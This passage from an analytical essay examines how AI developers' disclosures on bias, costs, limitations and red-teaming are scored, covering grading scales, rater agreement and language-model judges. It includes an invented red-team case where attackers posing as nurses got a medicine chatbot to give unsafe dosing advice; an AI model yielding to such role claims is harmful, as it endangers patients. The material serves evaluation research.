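At least eight of the 16 companies described how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues dispute parts of those accounts. Meta claimed to have met the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the team credited that material only under public reporting. Salesforce cited a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws) but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The team praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment next to the actions the company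 has taken, but did not treat the page as proof of compliance.

*MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies about their commitments in 2024, a year after they signed, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of public reporting. That seems at odds with the average score of 64 percent, but less so with the 51 percent average that excludes the two easiest items.

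The commitments remained in place after Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, as the conference version notes. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 now covers some of those issues. The promise still goes further on bias, everyday limitations and red-team results, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

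Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report, for example six months after signing. Either change would leave outside scorers with less to interpret.

### One indicator and two documents

A better yes/no indicator for adversarial testing than the one in the study might read: "The developer states what happened when testers deliberately tried to make this model fail or behave harmfully before its release." The rules could accept either a number or a description of the outcome, but exclude results for an earlier model and statements that only say testing took place. Two scorers using these rules would probably agree on most documents.

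Two invented documents each describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In document A, the developer writes: "Experts attacked the model before launch. It occasionally gave unsafe advice about doses, and we have addressed this."

In document B, the developer reports that six pharmacists and six professional red-teamers spent 300 hours trying to get unsafe dosing advice from the release version, with its filters on. Two other pharmacists judged every answer against the drug's printed guidance. The chatbot gave unsafe advice in 45 of 900 conversations, or 5 percent, and in 38 of those 45 the attacker had posed as a nurse. The developer then changed how the model treats claims about the user's profession and repeated the 900 attacks, nine of which succeeded.

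Both documents pass. A hospital that reads document B learns which trick worked and how much the fix reduced its success rate, so it can decide whether 1 percent is acceptable for its patients. Document A shows only that a problem existed, since "occasionally" could mean one conversation in a thousand or one in ten, and "addressed" could mean anything from retraining the model to adding a warning label.

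The scorer could be stricter and require the number of attempts and successes. Document A would then fail, but it would get the same zero as a document that never mentions testing. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Google and Palantir both got a zero for adversarial testing, although Google described three kinds of external testing and the team found nothing for Palantir. A yes/no item has only one threshold, so wherever the scorer sets it, documents of very different depth get the same score.

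Splitting the item into several helps more. The scorer could keep the original indicator and add five others, checking whether the developer reports the number of attempts and successes, who the attackers were and how long they worked, what counted as a success, which version and safeguards they faced, and what happened when testers repeated the attacks after a fix. Document A would then score one out of six, and document B would score six. A graded scale can make similar distinctions within a single item.

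Wang and colleagues defend their format the same way, noting that many small yes/no items can add up to a more complex score. But the rubric grows quickly, and a subject with six items counts six times as much as a subject with one unless the scorer adjusts the weights. Each new item can also be as shallow as the old one. If a developer's testers made three attempts in an afternoon, and the developer answered all six questions about them in a short paragraph, it would get the same six points as document B.

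## Grading depth and checking that graders agree

A graded scale can distinguish between documents that pass the same yes/no item, if scorers apply it consistently. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 model releases from 0 to 3 and checked how consistently their scorers used the scale.

They graded each release on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. They treated everything a developer published at launch as one source, so each release got one grade per subject.

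### The scale from 0 to 3

The table gives an invented disclosure for each of the four grades. All four are about gender bias in a fictional chatbot that drafts job references.

| Grade | Criterion in the study | Invented disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the subject, or only a generic reference | "Language models learn from human writing, and fairness matters to us." |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check the model for gender bias." |
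| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model praised leadership in 41 percent of references for men and 33 percent of those for women." |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context | "We asked the release version for 2,000 references, half with a man's first name and half with a woman's. The requests were otherwise identical. Two reviewers marked whether each reference praised the applicant's leadership. It did in 41 percent of those for men and 33 percent of those for women. We used only English names, so the gap may differ elsewhere." |

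The last version lets a reader work out whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 references in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so an 8-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 in each group, the standard error would be about 7 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. The disclosure that scores 2 leaves out the number of references, so its readers can't tell which case applies.

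Grades 0 and 1 are probably the hardest to tell apart. A generic reference gets a 0, but one of the study's examples of a 1 is "Our model can exhibit X". "Language models can be biased" would therefore get a 0 and "Our model can be biased" a 1, although a reader learns almost nothing from either. The criteria for a 2 also differ slightly between the main text, which requires concrete results, and the appendix, which allows concrete information about "methods or results". A developer that described its test but withheld the outcome could get a 1 under the main text's wording and a 2 under the appendix's.

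A developer that admits it ran no evaluation gets a 0, the same as one that never mentions the subject. Reuel and colleagues found no such admissions, so the rule did not affect their results. The rule is debatable, because a buyer who reads "We did not test for gender bias" knows to run a test, while "We check for gender bias" is less useful but earns a 1. A scorer could keep the 0 and record the admission separately, much as Staufer and colleagues distinguished "None" from "None found" in their index of agents.

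Reuel and colleagues graded what developers had reported and left the soundness of the evaluations to future work. An evaluation can therefore score a 3 even if the test was poor or the reported result was false.

### Different criteria for costs

Environmental and financial costs needed their own criteria because developers don't measure their electricity use or computing bills by running benchmarks. A release can earn a 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip or the training time, from which an outsider could estimate the cost. A 2 requires a concrete figure for a substantial part of building or hosting the model. A 3 also requires context and an explanation of how the developer arrived at the figure. Reuel and colleagues ignored the prices developers charge customers because those reflect product strategy more than the cost of the system.

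Hardware details earn only a 1 because they aren't enough to estimate emissions closely. Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model for 30 days on 1,000 chips that draw 700 watts each. A reader can calculate that the chips used 504 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling, but the emissions depend on the local power supply. They would be about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour and 252 tonnes at 500 grams, so the estimate spans a tenfold range if the reader doesn't know where the data center is. Even developers may struggle to narrow that range. One person interviewed for the study complained that some computing providers won't reveal the zip code of their data centers.

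These criteria make a score of 1 easier to earn on the two cost subjects than on the other five. A developer that names its chips only for technical reasons can get one point for environmental costs and another for financial costs. Lightricks and AIForever, with one release each in the sample, scored 1 on both cost subjects and 0 on the rest. A single line about hardware would produce those scores. Averaging all seven subjects would credit a developer with some disclosure of societal risk just for naming its chips, so it is safer to report the cost subjects separately.

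### Why page counts are a poor substitute

None of the criteria depend on length, so a page count can't replace grading, though it would be much quicker. The invented disclosure that earns a 3 fits in a short paragraph. Ten pages on a developer's commitment to fairness would earn a 0 if they described no evaluation and no risk specific to the model. A page count also includes chapters on other subjects, such as capabilities, and varies with charts and page layout.

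### How often two scorers gave the same grade

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research graded items for Reuel and colleagues. Usually one person graded each item, and the team made spot checks. To measure inter-annotator agreement, a second person independently graded a sample of 390 items. Of these, 140 came from release documents (20 releases, each graded on seven subjects) and 250 from material published later, mostly by third parties. The graders discussed their disagreements, and a lead author made the final decision.

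The two scorers gave the same grade to 333 of the 390 items, or 85.4 percent. They differed by one grade on 42 items, by two on 13 and by the maximum of three on 2. The paper reports these counts only for both groups combined, so it is unclear how many of the larger disagreements involved release documents.

Whether 85 percent agreement is good depends on how often the scorers would have agreed by chance. Suppose two scorers each check 100 items and mark a disclosure as present or absent. They agree on 90 items, marking 85 absent and 5 present. Of the other 10, scorer A alone marks five present and scorer B alone marks the other five present. Their raw agreement is 0.90.

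Each scorer has marked 90 items absent and 10 present. If they had handed out those marks at random, both would have marked an item absent with a probability of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and both would have marked it present with a probability of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the scorers achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

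Kappa is 1 when two scorers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The low figure here reflects a real weakness, because scorer B agreed on only five of the ten items that scorer A marked present. Almost all their agreement comes from items that both marked absent. A scorer who marked all 100 items absent without opening a document would also agree with A on 90, but the agreement expected by chance would then be 0.90, so kappa would be 0.

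Scorers of release documents often face this problem because most of what they look for is missing. In Reuel and colleagues' sample, the share of releases that disclosed nothing on a subject ranged from 50 percent for sensitive content to 92 percent for the labor of data workers and moderators. Two people who randomly gave zeros to 92 percent of releases would agree about 85 percent of the time on whether a release disclosed anything about labor. The real scorers gave the same grade about as often across all subjects.

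Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments had a raw agreement of 75.6 percent, lower than in the example above. Its expected agreement was also lower, at about 0.50, so its kappa is higher, at about 0.51.

Kappa's drawback is that it depends on how common the disclosures are as well as on the scorers. If the two scorers in the example still disagreed on 10 items, but agreed that 45 were present and 45 absent, kappa would rise to 0.80. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided kappa for a related reason when measuring how far the errors of AI judges overlap. Scorers can best address this drawback by publishing the full table of marks next to kappa, so that readers can see how often the two scorers agreed on the disclosures that at least one of them found.

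### Weighting large disagreements on an ordered scale

In its basic form, Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a 0 against a 3 counts as much as a 2 against a 3. On a depth scale the first is much worse, because one scorer found nothing where the other found a full account. A weighted statistic penalizes larger gaps more heavily. A common choice is to square the gap, which gives penalties of 1, 4 and 9 for gaps of one, two and three grades. The study's scorers differed by more than one grade on 15 of the 57 items they disagreed on, and with squared penalties those 15 would account for 70 of the 112 penalty points.

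Reuel and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to weighted kappa. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so it too is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It suits their study because it works when different pairs of people score different items. They chose the ordinal version, which bases the distance between two grades on how many of the assigned scores lie in that part of the scale, rather than assuming that the grades are evenly spaced.

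Alpha was 0.75 for the release documents and 0.83 for the later material. By a common rule of thumb, scoring is reliable at 0.80 or above, and values between about 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Agreement on the release documents was therefore acceptable but not strong. One possible reason for the gap is that research papers usually describe their methods in full, whereas release documents contain more sentences that fall between two grades.

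The sample was also too small to test agreement well on some subjects. The 140 items are about 11 percent of the 1,302 grades for release documents, and only 8 percent of releases disclosed anything on labor. A random sample of 20 releases would probably include only one or two that did, so the alpha of 0.75 is almost no evidence that scorers can tell a 1 from a 3 on that subject. A better check would deliberately include more items that the first scorer graded 1 or higher and report agreement for each subject.

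### Strict scorers and ambiguous documents

A few strict scorers can distort a comparison even when overall agreement is good. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reports got lower grades than third-party ones, and a strict scorer who graded mostly developers' reports could have widened that gap. To test for this, they refitted their statistical model with a term for each scorer's severity on each subject, and then again with a further term for each item that two scorers had graded. Developers' reports still scored lower on all seven subjects. The estimated probability that they scored lower was 1.0 for six subjects and 0.98 for labor.

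The version with both terms fitted the data much better. On five of the seven subjects, grades varied more from item to item than from scorer to scorer. For sensitive content, the standard deviations were 1.50 for items and 0.31 for scorers. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from particular documents that scorers read differently, rather than from strict or lenient scorers. A scoring guide with worked examples of borderline passages would probably help more than replacing a scorer.

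Agreement can be much lower when scorers judge quality. For *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written documentation for models and datasets, two doctoral students rated 100 cards on scales from 1 to 5. They had detailed rubrics and practice examples, but their ratings correlated at only 0.44. This correlation is not directly comparable with alpha, because ratings that always differed by exactly one point would correlate perfectly. Still, people may well agree more readily on whether a document states its method than on how good the document is.

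### Scoring with language models

The AI Transparency Atlas (December 2025) replaces human scorers with language models. It first examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. A program that searched for fixed headings would miss much of this material, which is a good reason to use a language model.

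The developers then drew up a framework of 8 sections and 23 subsections, based on the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act and on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their software collects a model's public documentation, has several language-model agents judge how complete it is, and combines the judgments into a consensus score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

| Section | Weight | Subsections on the dashboard |
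|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 9 |
| Critical risk | 20% | 5 |
| Model details | 15% | 9 |
| Model data | 15% | 3 |
| Intended use | 10% | 3 |
| Model inputs and outputs | 6% | 3 |
| Model implementation and sustainability | 5% | 3 |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 1 |

The project's public dashboard lists 36 subsections, not 23, and covers 48 models. The project's developers may have revised the framework or published two versions of it.

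According to the dashboard, the scoring is all or nothing. A description of the model's architecture, for example, earns 4 points if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The software divides the points earned in a section by the points available, then multiplies the result by the section's weight. A model with 12 of the 15 points for model details gets 80 percent for that section, which adds 12 points (0.80 × 15) to a total out of 100.

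This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the Atlas that a surface-level mention of a safety evaluation scores lower than a comprehensive account. The agents could treat a surface mention as absent, but a bare result and a fully explained one would still earn the same points. The invented disclosures graded 1, 2 and 3 above might all earn full marks. The Atlas measures completeness more than depth of disclosure. On its dashboard, for example, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both have 100 percent for safety evaluation, so a reader can't tell which developer's account goes deeper.

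The dashboard also reports no comparison with human scorers, so agreement among several agents is the main evidence that a score is right.

### Whether agreement among models shows accuracy

Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Kohli tested this with nine language models from seven model families. Each model labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

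The models' majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs. If the models had made their mistakes independently at the same error rates, the vote would have been right on about 94 percent. The best single model did about as well as the panel, at 71.8 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 percent of the time.

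A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. Kohli's sample had equal numbers of pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot, so the panel might be more accurate on an easier set.

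More capable models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known preferences. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

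Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the overlap across companies (0.42) was about the same as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

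Neither experiment involved grading documents. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer because it tested automated judges on rubrics with ordered levels. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and language models tended to place items lower than the human raters did. The models may avoid the top level, but the data can't distinguish this from other causes, such as reading the rubric too literally. On a scale from 0 to 3, a panel of models that avoid the top level could unanimously give a 2 to disclosures that people would give a 3, which would understate the depth of the most detailed documents despite the strong agreement.

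### Checking an automated scorer

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a depth scale, two people could independently grade 200 passages, settle their disagreements and compare the agreed grades with the models'. The set should contain plenty of 1s, 2s and 3s, since a model that always answered 0 would look accurate on a random sample. Publishing a table of which grades the models confuse also helps, because it shows whether they penalize thorough developers by giving a 2 where people gave a 3, or reward vague ones by giving a 1 to a generic sentence.

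Agreement between human graders is a useful benchmark for a model grader. If two trained people reach an alpha of 0.75 on release documents, a similar alpha between a model and a person would be a respectable result. Getting the same grade when the same prompt is repeated would be weaker evidence, since the model could be repeating the same mistake.

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting standard for anyone who uses language models as judges. They ask users to test the judge for validity and reliability, and to disclose the model's version, the date they accessed it, the prompt and how they calculated the final score. They also warn that matching a reference, such as human grades, covers only one aspect of validity. Users should also consider what happens when people act on the scores. If a buyer rejects a model because an automated scorer missed a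 passage on page 200, the score has led to a worse decision than the buyer would have made without it.

Language models are easier to check when they only look for evidence. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gathered information by hand on six companies, including Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI, and used an AI agent to find material that the manual search might have missed. A person can read each passage the agent finds before awarding a point, so an irrelevant passage takes a few minutes to reject and doesn't affect the score. A passage that both the person and the agent miss still produces a false zero.

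## Scoring what developers say about limitations

To grade limitation statements by depth, a scorer first has to decide what a detailed statement contains. A statement is most useful when it describes the failure, under what conditions and how often it occurs, and what users should do about it.

Suppose a developer sells a model that summarizes contracts. It could write: "The model may make mistakes. Please check important information." That is true of every language model, so a law firm learns nothing from it. The developer could instead write: "The model left out the termination clause in 14 of 200 tests on contracts longer than 80 pages, and in 1 of 200 on contracts shorter than 20 pages. For long contracts, read the termination clause yourself." The firm can then rely on the summaries for short contracts and have a lawyer check one clause in the long ones. Without the page lengths, it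 would have to check every contract. It also needs the counts to judge whether the checking is worth a lawyer's time.

Developers don't need to give a rate for a failure that always happens under a known condition. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) quotes a model card's warning that a summary may leave out whatever comes after the first 1,024 tokens of a text. Users can work around this by splitting long documents. Another card says that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". This disclaimer restricts the model's use without describing a failure, so a hospital can't tell whether the model did badly at diagnosis or nobody tested it.

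On a scale from 0 to 3, a general disclaimer would score 0. Naming a failure of the particular model would score 1, and adding a measured result or an exact condition would raise the score to 2. A score of 3 would require all four parts (or three, if the failure is certain) and enough detail about the test for readers to judge the result.

### Limitations in model cards on Hugging Face

A large study by Liang and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest because it analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fewer than half of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The team searched for keywords to find sections on limitations, then used software to group the sentences by theme.

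| | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with a limitations section | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Limitations sections that discuss the training data | 30.1% | 51.4% |
| Limitations sections that discuss the model's weaknesses | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| Limitations sections that contain a disclaimer | 11.6% | 89.2% |

By comparison, 74.3 percent of all cards had a section on training. Multiplying the first row by the third suggests that only about 5 percent of all cards, and 21 of the 100 most downloaded, had a limitations section that discussed the model's own weaknesses. Some of those statements were vague. In one typical sentence, the developer warns only that a model "may have the same biases" as the model it was based on.

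The software probably missed some detailed statements too. At least 31 percent of the limitations sections fitted none of the three themes. The team also removed tables before the analysis, so it did not count tables of error rates, which are often the most precise way to report a limitation.

The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.28 percentage points a week, after adjusting for the type of model. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. A simpler possible explanation is an influx of hobbyists who wrote short cards, which could have produced the same decline even if established developers had changed nothing. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, and the analysis did not adjust for who had uploaded them.

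Much of the risk text in model cards is copied. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14 percent, or about 64,000, reported any risks. Of those, 96 percent repeated the risk text of one of 2,672 cards word for word, so only about 0.6 percent of all the cards had distinct risk text. Copying can be reasonable, since a model made by slightly adjusting another probably keeps most of its weaknesses. But further training can remove some weaknesses and add others, and the copied text won't show which. A scorer can compare the developer's card with the original model's and grade only what the developer has added or confirmed.

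After reviewing earlier papers and working with 16 developers, Rao and colleagues concluded that a better risk section would list risks specific to the model, present them clearly, rank them, connect them to real uses and suggest remedies. They then built a tool that drafts such a section from other models' cards and 649 reports of real incidents. They asked 50 developers to argue for adopting a model in a hiring system, and 74 percent preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card for this task. In a later experiment, developers, designers and media professionals chose more cautiously between two models when they had the tool's reports.

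These results suggest that people use specific information when they have it. However, the tool predicts a model's risks from other models' records and doesn't test the model itself. A developer could use it to publish a section full of plausible failures and remedies without having observed any of them. That is a good reason to require a measured result or an exact condition for a score of 2.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines. They closely read five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Almost all ten described intended uses. Fewer discussed limitations, and often only superficially, with a note or disclaimer about possible bias. None explained a trade-off between design goals, such as accuracy and fairness. Ten cards are too few to estimate how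 common these gaps are, but earlier studies had praised half the cards, so carelessness among hobbyists can't fully explain the gaps. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards as marketing tools.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that roughly 60 percent of its 100 Hugging Face cards covered out-of-scope uses, while more than 90 percent covered the model's architecture. The 60 percent figure doesn't show an improvement on the 17.4 percent from 2022, because a developer can list unsuitable uses without mentioning any failures.

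### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index had separate indicators for limitations in its first two editions. In 2023, Stanford CRFM scored ten developers on whether they described their model's limitations, whether they demonstrated any, and whether third parties could evaluate those limitations. Eight developers got the point for description and nine for third-party evaluation. Only Cohere got the point for demonstration, although eight developers demonstrated their models' capabilities.

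The developers together earned 18 of the 30 available points for limitations, or 60 percent. They earned 62 percent for capabilities, so they appear almost as open about what their models do badly as about what they do well. But half of the 18 points were for third-party evaluation, and they went to the same nine developers that let outsiders query their models. Such access helps other people find limitations without adding to what the developer itself discloses. Without the third-party evaluation indicator, the score falls to 9 of 20, or 45 percent. Eight of those nine points were for describing limitations, an indicator that Stanford CRFM itself calls very generous. Amazon and AI21 Labs each got one of the three points for limitations without describing any.

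None of the three indicators measured how often a failure occurred. The closest item was in a separate category, trustworthiness, which covered tests of hallucination, robustness and similar problems. Only OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs got the point for such tests. AI21 Labs got no credit for describing its model's limitations, which suggests that a scorer should read the two categories together.

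*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same indicators to 14 developers. It reports higher scores in every category except data access, so the limitations score must have risen above 60 percent. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the descriptions became more detailed, since the scorers usually rounded half-points up. The average for trustworthiness was still only 29 percent. Developers also disclosed less about risks when an indicator required more than a description. Of the 14 developers, 12 described risks, but only 5 evaluated unintentional harm.

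*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, merged limitations, risks and trustworthiness into a single category with five indicators. To satisfy them all, a developer must disclose the risks it considered, the results of its evaluations, the code and prompts needed to repeat them, and two kinds of information about outside evaluators. This requires more than describing limitations, but it leaves no separate limitations score to compare with earlier years. A developer could apparently do well in the merged category by reporting tests for bioweapons and cyberattacks while saying little about invented citations. Anyone who wants to measure disclosure of everyday failures would need to score it separately.

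### Grading statements from 2026 model cards

Each illustrative grade below applies to one statement from a card published in autumn 2026, not to the whole card. The descriptions of the Gemini card come from thezvi's review.

| Model and statement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon: "general limitations of frontier models such as hallucinations" | 0 | This applies to every frontier model. |
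| Gemini 4 Argon: occasional slowdowns and timeouts | 1 | Google names a failure that users may meet but gives no rate or condition. |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: "output quality varies by language" | 1 | Anthropic names the factor that matters, but not which languages do worse or by how much. |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: without access to sources, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones | 2 | Anthropic gives the failure, the condition and a measured comparison with a named model. |

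The statement about languages is the hardest to grade. A strict scorer could give it a 0 because almost any language model's output varies in quality by language, while one who also counts the benchmark results on page 200 of the same card could give it a 2.

The comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 is useful because it affects a buyer's choice. A company that loses more from a wrong answer than from no answer could supply Mythos 5.1 with documents or keep using Mythos 5. To give a score of 3, a scorer would look for the number of questions, both models' error rates, how the answers were marked and some advice to users.

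### When limitations are scattered through a document

Developers often report limitations under headings other than "Limitations". In the cards that Liang and colleagues studied, 8.1 percent of the sections on uses contained warnings about misuse or unsuitable uses. Limitations are more scattered in a 200-page system card, where a developer may report the model's factual errors in one chapter, its medical errors in another and its failures at computer tasks in a third.

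To measure how much searchers miss, Wan and colleagues compared their team's manual search on six companies with their AI agent's. For each company, the agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found more on 8. The team's errors were mostly oversights, while the agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't. The agent did best on indicators about how people use the model, where it often found details the team missed. It did worse on training data and computing, which the researchers attribute to the need to read a few documents in depth. Limitations can call for both kinds of search, since a developer may put a one-line warning in the introduction and the evidence in a table near the end.

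After finding the passages, the scorer should group them by the failure they describe and grade each group once. Otherwise Anthropic would get one grade for the sentence about languages and another for the benchmark results, as if it had disclosed two limitations. The scorer can also grade the most obvious passage on its own, to show how much a hurried buyer would learn.

### When more testing reveals more failures

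A developer that tests its model thoroughly will usually have more failures to report. Suppose two equally good models each make the same dangerous error once in every 1,000 uses. A developer that runs 100 tests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the error, while one that runs 3,000 tests has about a 95 percent chance. Probably only the second developer will disclose the error, so a buyer who prefers the model with fewer listed failures would choose the one that was tested less.

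A developer may also disclose nothing about a test because it never ran one. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked companies why they had not disclosed certain information, and some said that they didn't have it and that producing it would be costly.

Developers may also worry that a frank card will drive users away. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. Downloads rose by 29 percent for one batch of 16 models. For the other 26, they changed about as much as downloads of similar models without new cards. The samples were small, and the cards covered much more than limitations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of admitting a failure. But it suggests that developers can document their models more fully without losing users.

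Averaging grades can penalize a developer for disclosing more. If a developer describes one failure in enough detail for a 3, its average is 3. If it then adds three brief warnings that each earn a 1, its average falls to 1.5, even though readers know more than before. Adding up the grades instead can reward quantity over detail, because ten vague warnings (10 points) would outscore three detailed accounts (9 points).

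A scorer can avoid both problems by choosing a list of topics in advance, such as invented facts, weaker performance in some languages, trouble with long documents and failed computer tasks. Each topic gets one grade for everything the developer says about it, or a 0 if the developer doesn't mention it. A developer then can't lose points by adding warnings or gain them by repeating itself. The list will leave out unusual failures that only a thorough developer would discover, so the scorer should record those separately.

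The same rules should give credit for tests that the model did well on. If a developer reports no missing clauses in 100 randomly chosen contracts, a reader can calculate that the true failure rate is probably below about 3 percent, because a model with a 3 percent failure rate would pass all 100 tests only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If the developer reports only that it "found no significant problems", the reader can't calculate this, and the statement should score no more than 1.

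## Scoring what developers say about adversarial testing

The result of testing a summarizer on 200 contracts depends on the model and the contracts, but the result of an adversarial test also depends on how skilled the attackers are and how hard they try. If 1 percent of attacks succeed, the defenses may be strong or the attempts may have been weak. Readers can't tell which unless the developer describes the attacks as well as their outcome.

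### What readers need to know

| What the developer reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who attacked, and their expertise | A virologist may recognize a dangerous answer that a general tester would consider harmless. |
| Time and resources | Ten people will usually find more in a month than in an afternoon. |
| Access | Testers who can switch off the product's filters learn how the model behaves without them. |
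| Model version | The developer may have changed the model after the test. |
| Safeguards | A filter may have blocked attacks that would have worked on the model alone. |
| What counted as a success | Graders could treat a partly useful answer as a success or as a failure. |
| How often attacks succeeded | A rate means little without the number of attempts and the number of different tasks. |

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up a similar list from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with experts. They also recommend that evaluators disclose how the developer chose and paid them, and when the result stops applying, for example after further training.

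### Context in 20 evaluation reports

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Thirteen came from developers and seven from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The reports cover many kinds of evaluation, not only red teaming. On each item, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

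The scores measure how thoroughly developers reported a test, not how well they ran it. A team could earn a 2 by disclosing that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why, whereas Reuel and colleagues would have given no credit for that.

| Feature | Average (out of 2) | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the team evaluated | 1.25 | No report gave conditions under which the result would expire. |
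| How | 1.15 | All gave at least an overview, but only some described in detail the software around the model. |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | Six described some form of review. |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | Twelve gave their expertise, and three gave their background. |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | Seven gave some information. |
| Integrity (how the developer chose and paid evaluators) | 0.15 | Three gave some information. |

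The average was 0.86 across these six features and three general items: justifications, assumptions and limitations. The figure for review is inflated because the feature also covers executive summaries, contact details and definitions of terms, so a report could get a 1 without disclosing whether anyone had checked it.

No report got a 2 for access or for integrity, so even the best ones left readers unsure how much the testers could do and who paid them. The seven reports from outside evaluators averaged 0.97 overall, compared with 0.80 for the developers' 13, but none of the seven got a point for integrity. Cohere and Google earned the only three integrity points, and Staufer and colleagues note that details about integrity tended to concern the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not the evaluators.

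Few rules ask for this information. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that the team examined, eight called for reporting on the integrity of the process and two for reporting on evaluators' access. None of the six company policies covered access. An expert the team interviewed said the gaps also arise because evaluators run short of time and because some believe the technical details are enough to show a test's quality.

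The scale has only three levels, and the newest of these reports is more than a year and a half old. The averages are a better guide to what developers tend to leave out than to what current system cards contain.

### Biology and chemistry tests in three model reports

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is narrower and more detailed. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. These tests use fixed questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed. The standard excludes red teaming, but it covers much of the context a red-teaming report would also need: the model version, the active safeguards, and elicitation (what testers did to get the model's best performance). Fixed tests are easier to describe than weeks of improvised attacks, so they are a fair check of whether developers report the basics.

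*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether each criterion was satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, though only one made the first assessment of Gemini. All three researchers then settled the disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies to object.

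They counted 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones. Sixteen of the 23 were partly met by at least one company for at least one test, and eight were fully met by at least one. No company met the remaining seven.

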